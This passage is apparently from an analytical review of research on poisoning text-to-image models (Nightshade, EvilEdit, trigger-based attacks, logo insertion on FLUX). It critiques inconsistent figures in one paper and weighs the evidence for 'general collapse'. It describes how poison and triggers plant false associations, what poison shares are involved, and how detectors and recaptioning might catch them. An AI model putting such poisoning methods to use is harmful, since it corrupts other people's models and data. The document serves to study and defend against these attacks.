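
Several numbers in *Awakening the Hydra* repeat where they should not. EvilEdit has the same scores on LAION, COCO and ImageNet, although the original model's scores differ between the three, so the EvilEdit results probably come from a single test. On LAION, Nightshade and BAGM have identical FIDs with both 150 and 500 pairs (21.27 and 21.57). Nightshade's four scores on COCO with 50 pairs also reappear in a different experiment, which supposedly used LAION and a simplified version of the paper's own method.

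The automatic accuracy scores have another problem. Wang and colleagues say an image passes if its CLIP score is above the 25th percentile for clean images. By that rule, about 75% of the original model's images should pass, but the paper reports 96%. The threshold may have come from a different set of images. The human scores do not depend on the threshold and show a similar decline for Nightshade.

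These errors make small differences in the table unreliable and weaken the evidence that Nightshade left FID unchanged. Wang and colleagues also show example images and attention maps that become more distorted as the number of pairs grows. The distorted maps agree with the scattered maps that Ding and colleagues found, but a few examples cannot establish how often this distortion occurs.

### Five hundred false meanings without collapse

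Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained usable with the method Wang and colleagues designed to prevent collapse. Accuracy on prompts without triggers was 98% with 50 pairs and 97% with 500, and FID rose only from 18.9 to 20.1. With 500 pairs, the triggers still produced the destination in 98% of images.

This matters for the theory that general collapse happens when a model runs out of capacity, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 evidently has room for at least 500 additional associations if each has its own trigger. In ordinary poisoning, "bird" has to mean both a bird and a chandelier, so the new association conflicts with the old one. That conflict may therefore matter more than the number of associations. The comparison is imperfect because this method also trains the text encoder, which the Chicago group kept frozen.

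In another test, Wang and colleagues applied six different attacks to one model, one after another, including Nightshade and EvilEdit. They divided 50 concept pairs among the attacks, about eight each. When their own method went first, the model still drew 91% of that method's concepts correctly after the other five attacks when prompts contained no trigger. The six attacks did not ruin the model at this scale, at least for the few concepts they tested.

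### Papers that repeat the claim

*Awakening the Hydra* describes general collapse as a finding of several studies and cites three papers. One is by Ding and colleagues, but the other two do not provide independent evidence of general collapse.

*Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (2020) is about matching images with texts without labelled pairs. It helped inspire the alignment difficulty measure, but it does not involve poisoning an image generator.

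The remaining paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues, studies models that train repeatedly on their own output, which Ding and colleagues treat as a different problem. Of the three citations, then, only the Chicago group's own work reports general collapse, and the other two cover different subjects.

Other papers repeat the group's findings in the same way. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) says that poisoning "dog" can damage related words, but it takes this finding from the original Nightshade paper and adds no new test of bleed-through or general collapse.

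### Models with newer designs

No published test appears to show whether poisoning hundreds of everyday words causes general collapse in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX or Qwen-Image. These models use transformers instead of the older U-Net and have larger text encoders, so results on models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL may not apply to them.

Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only with their own method. People judged 96% of its images from prompts without triggers to be correct, the same as for SDXL. Their scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this comparison match their earlier results for 50 pairs, so they probably used 50 pairs for the newer models too. They did not try the other attacks on these models, so we can't tell whether a newer design makes general collapse more or less likely.

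Jang and colleagues tested a different kind of poisoning on FLUX. They inserted a company's logo into training images but left the captions unchanged, so that the trained model would add the logo even when the prompt didn't mention it. They apparently altered every image in a training set from Midjourney. The logo then appeared in 24% of FLUX's pictures and 45% of SDXL's, although they warn against comparing models directly.

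The attack hardly affected how well images matched their prompts. The average CLIP score was 0.314 after fine-tuning on the original Midjourney images and 0.313 after the poisoned ones. Even a very large share of altered images doesn't have to ruin a model if the captions still describe the pictures. This fits earlier evidence that the kind of error matters as well as the amount, but it doesn't show how FLUX would respond to being taught false meanings for hundreds of words.

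Nightshade may also work differently on newer models because it tailors its alterations to a particular image encoder. If a new model's encoder still encodes an altered dog as a dog, the poison won't train the model to draw a cat instead. Dirty-label poison doesn't have this limitation, so it would be simpler for a first test on FLUX or Qwen-Image.

### Has poisoning damaged a deployed model?

No one has publicly documented general collapse in a deployed image generator. Nightshade cannot have affected the original training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, because both came out before Nightshade's public release in January 2024.

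Poisoning may have ruined a training run despite the lack of reports. A developer would probably notice general collapse before release, go back to an earlier copy of the model, and have little reason to announce the failure. Damage to how a model handles one uncommon word could reach the public more easily, but users might mistake it for an ordinary error.

In October 2023, Ben Zhao, who leads the Nightshade project, said that attackers would need thousands of poison images to do real damage to larger models, according to AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. The article also includes a comment that poisoning attacks had not yet appeared. Thousands of images might be enough to corrupt one word, but general collapse would probably take far more, since the lowest poison share in the Chicago group's attacks on 500 concepts was about 5%.

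### Why downloads are not evidence of harm

Nightshade, the tool that Shan and colleagues released, had more than 250,000 downloads in its first five days. *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) reports that by June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, the group's tool for protecting an artist's style, together had more than 8.8 million downloads. The combined figure does not show how many were for Nightshade, and one person may have downloaded the tools several times.

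A Nightshade download can harm a model only if the user alters some images and posts them, a developer collects them, and the alterations survive any processing. Enough of the images must also target the same words. If each of the 8.8 million downloads led to ten Nightshade images in a collection with 600 million clean ones, about 13% of the collection would be poisoned. If only one download in a hundred did so, the share would be about 0.15%. We therefore can't tell from the download count alone whether the share is above or below the 5% in the Chicago group's experiment.

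Nightshade can also work as a deterrent without damaging any model, if developers avoid artists' images because some might be poisoned. Zhao compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

Developers who do collect poisoned images may remove them before training. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on images they had altered with the publicly available protection tools. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. At that rate, it would miss about 4 of the 20,000 poison images in Ding and colleagues' largest clean-label attack.

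Such a detector would miss dirty-label images because they contain no hidden alterations, but automatic captioning would remove their false captions. The Chicago group used neither defence in its experiments on general collapse, so it might take much more poison to do the same damage to a model whose developer uses both.
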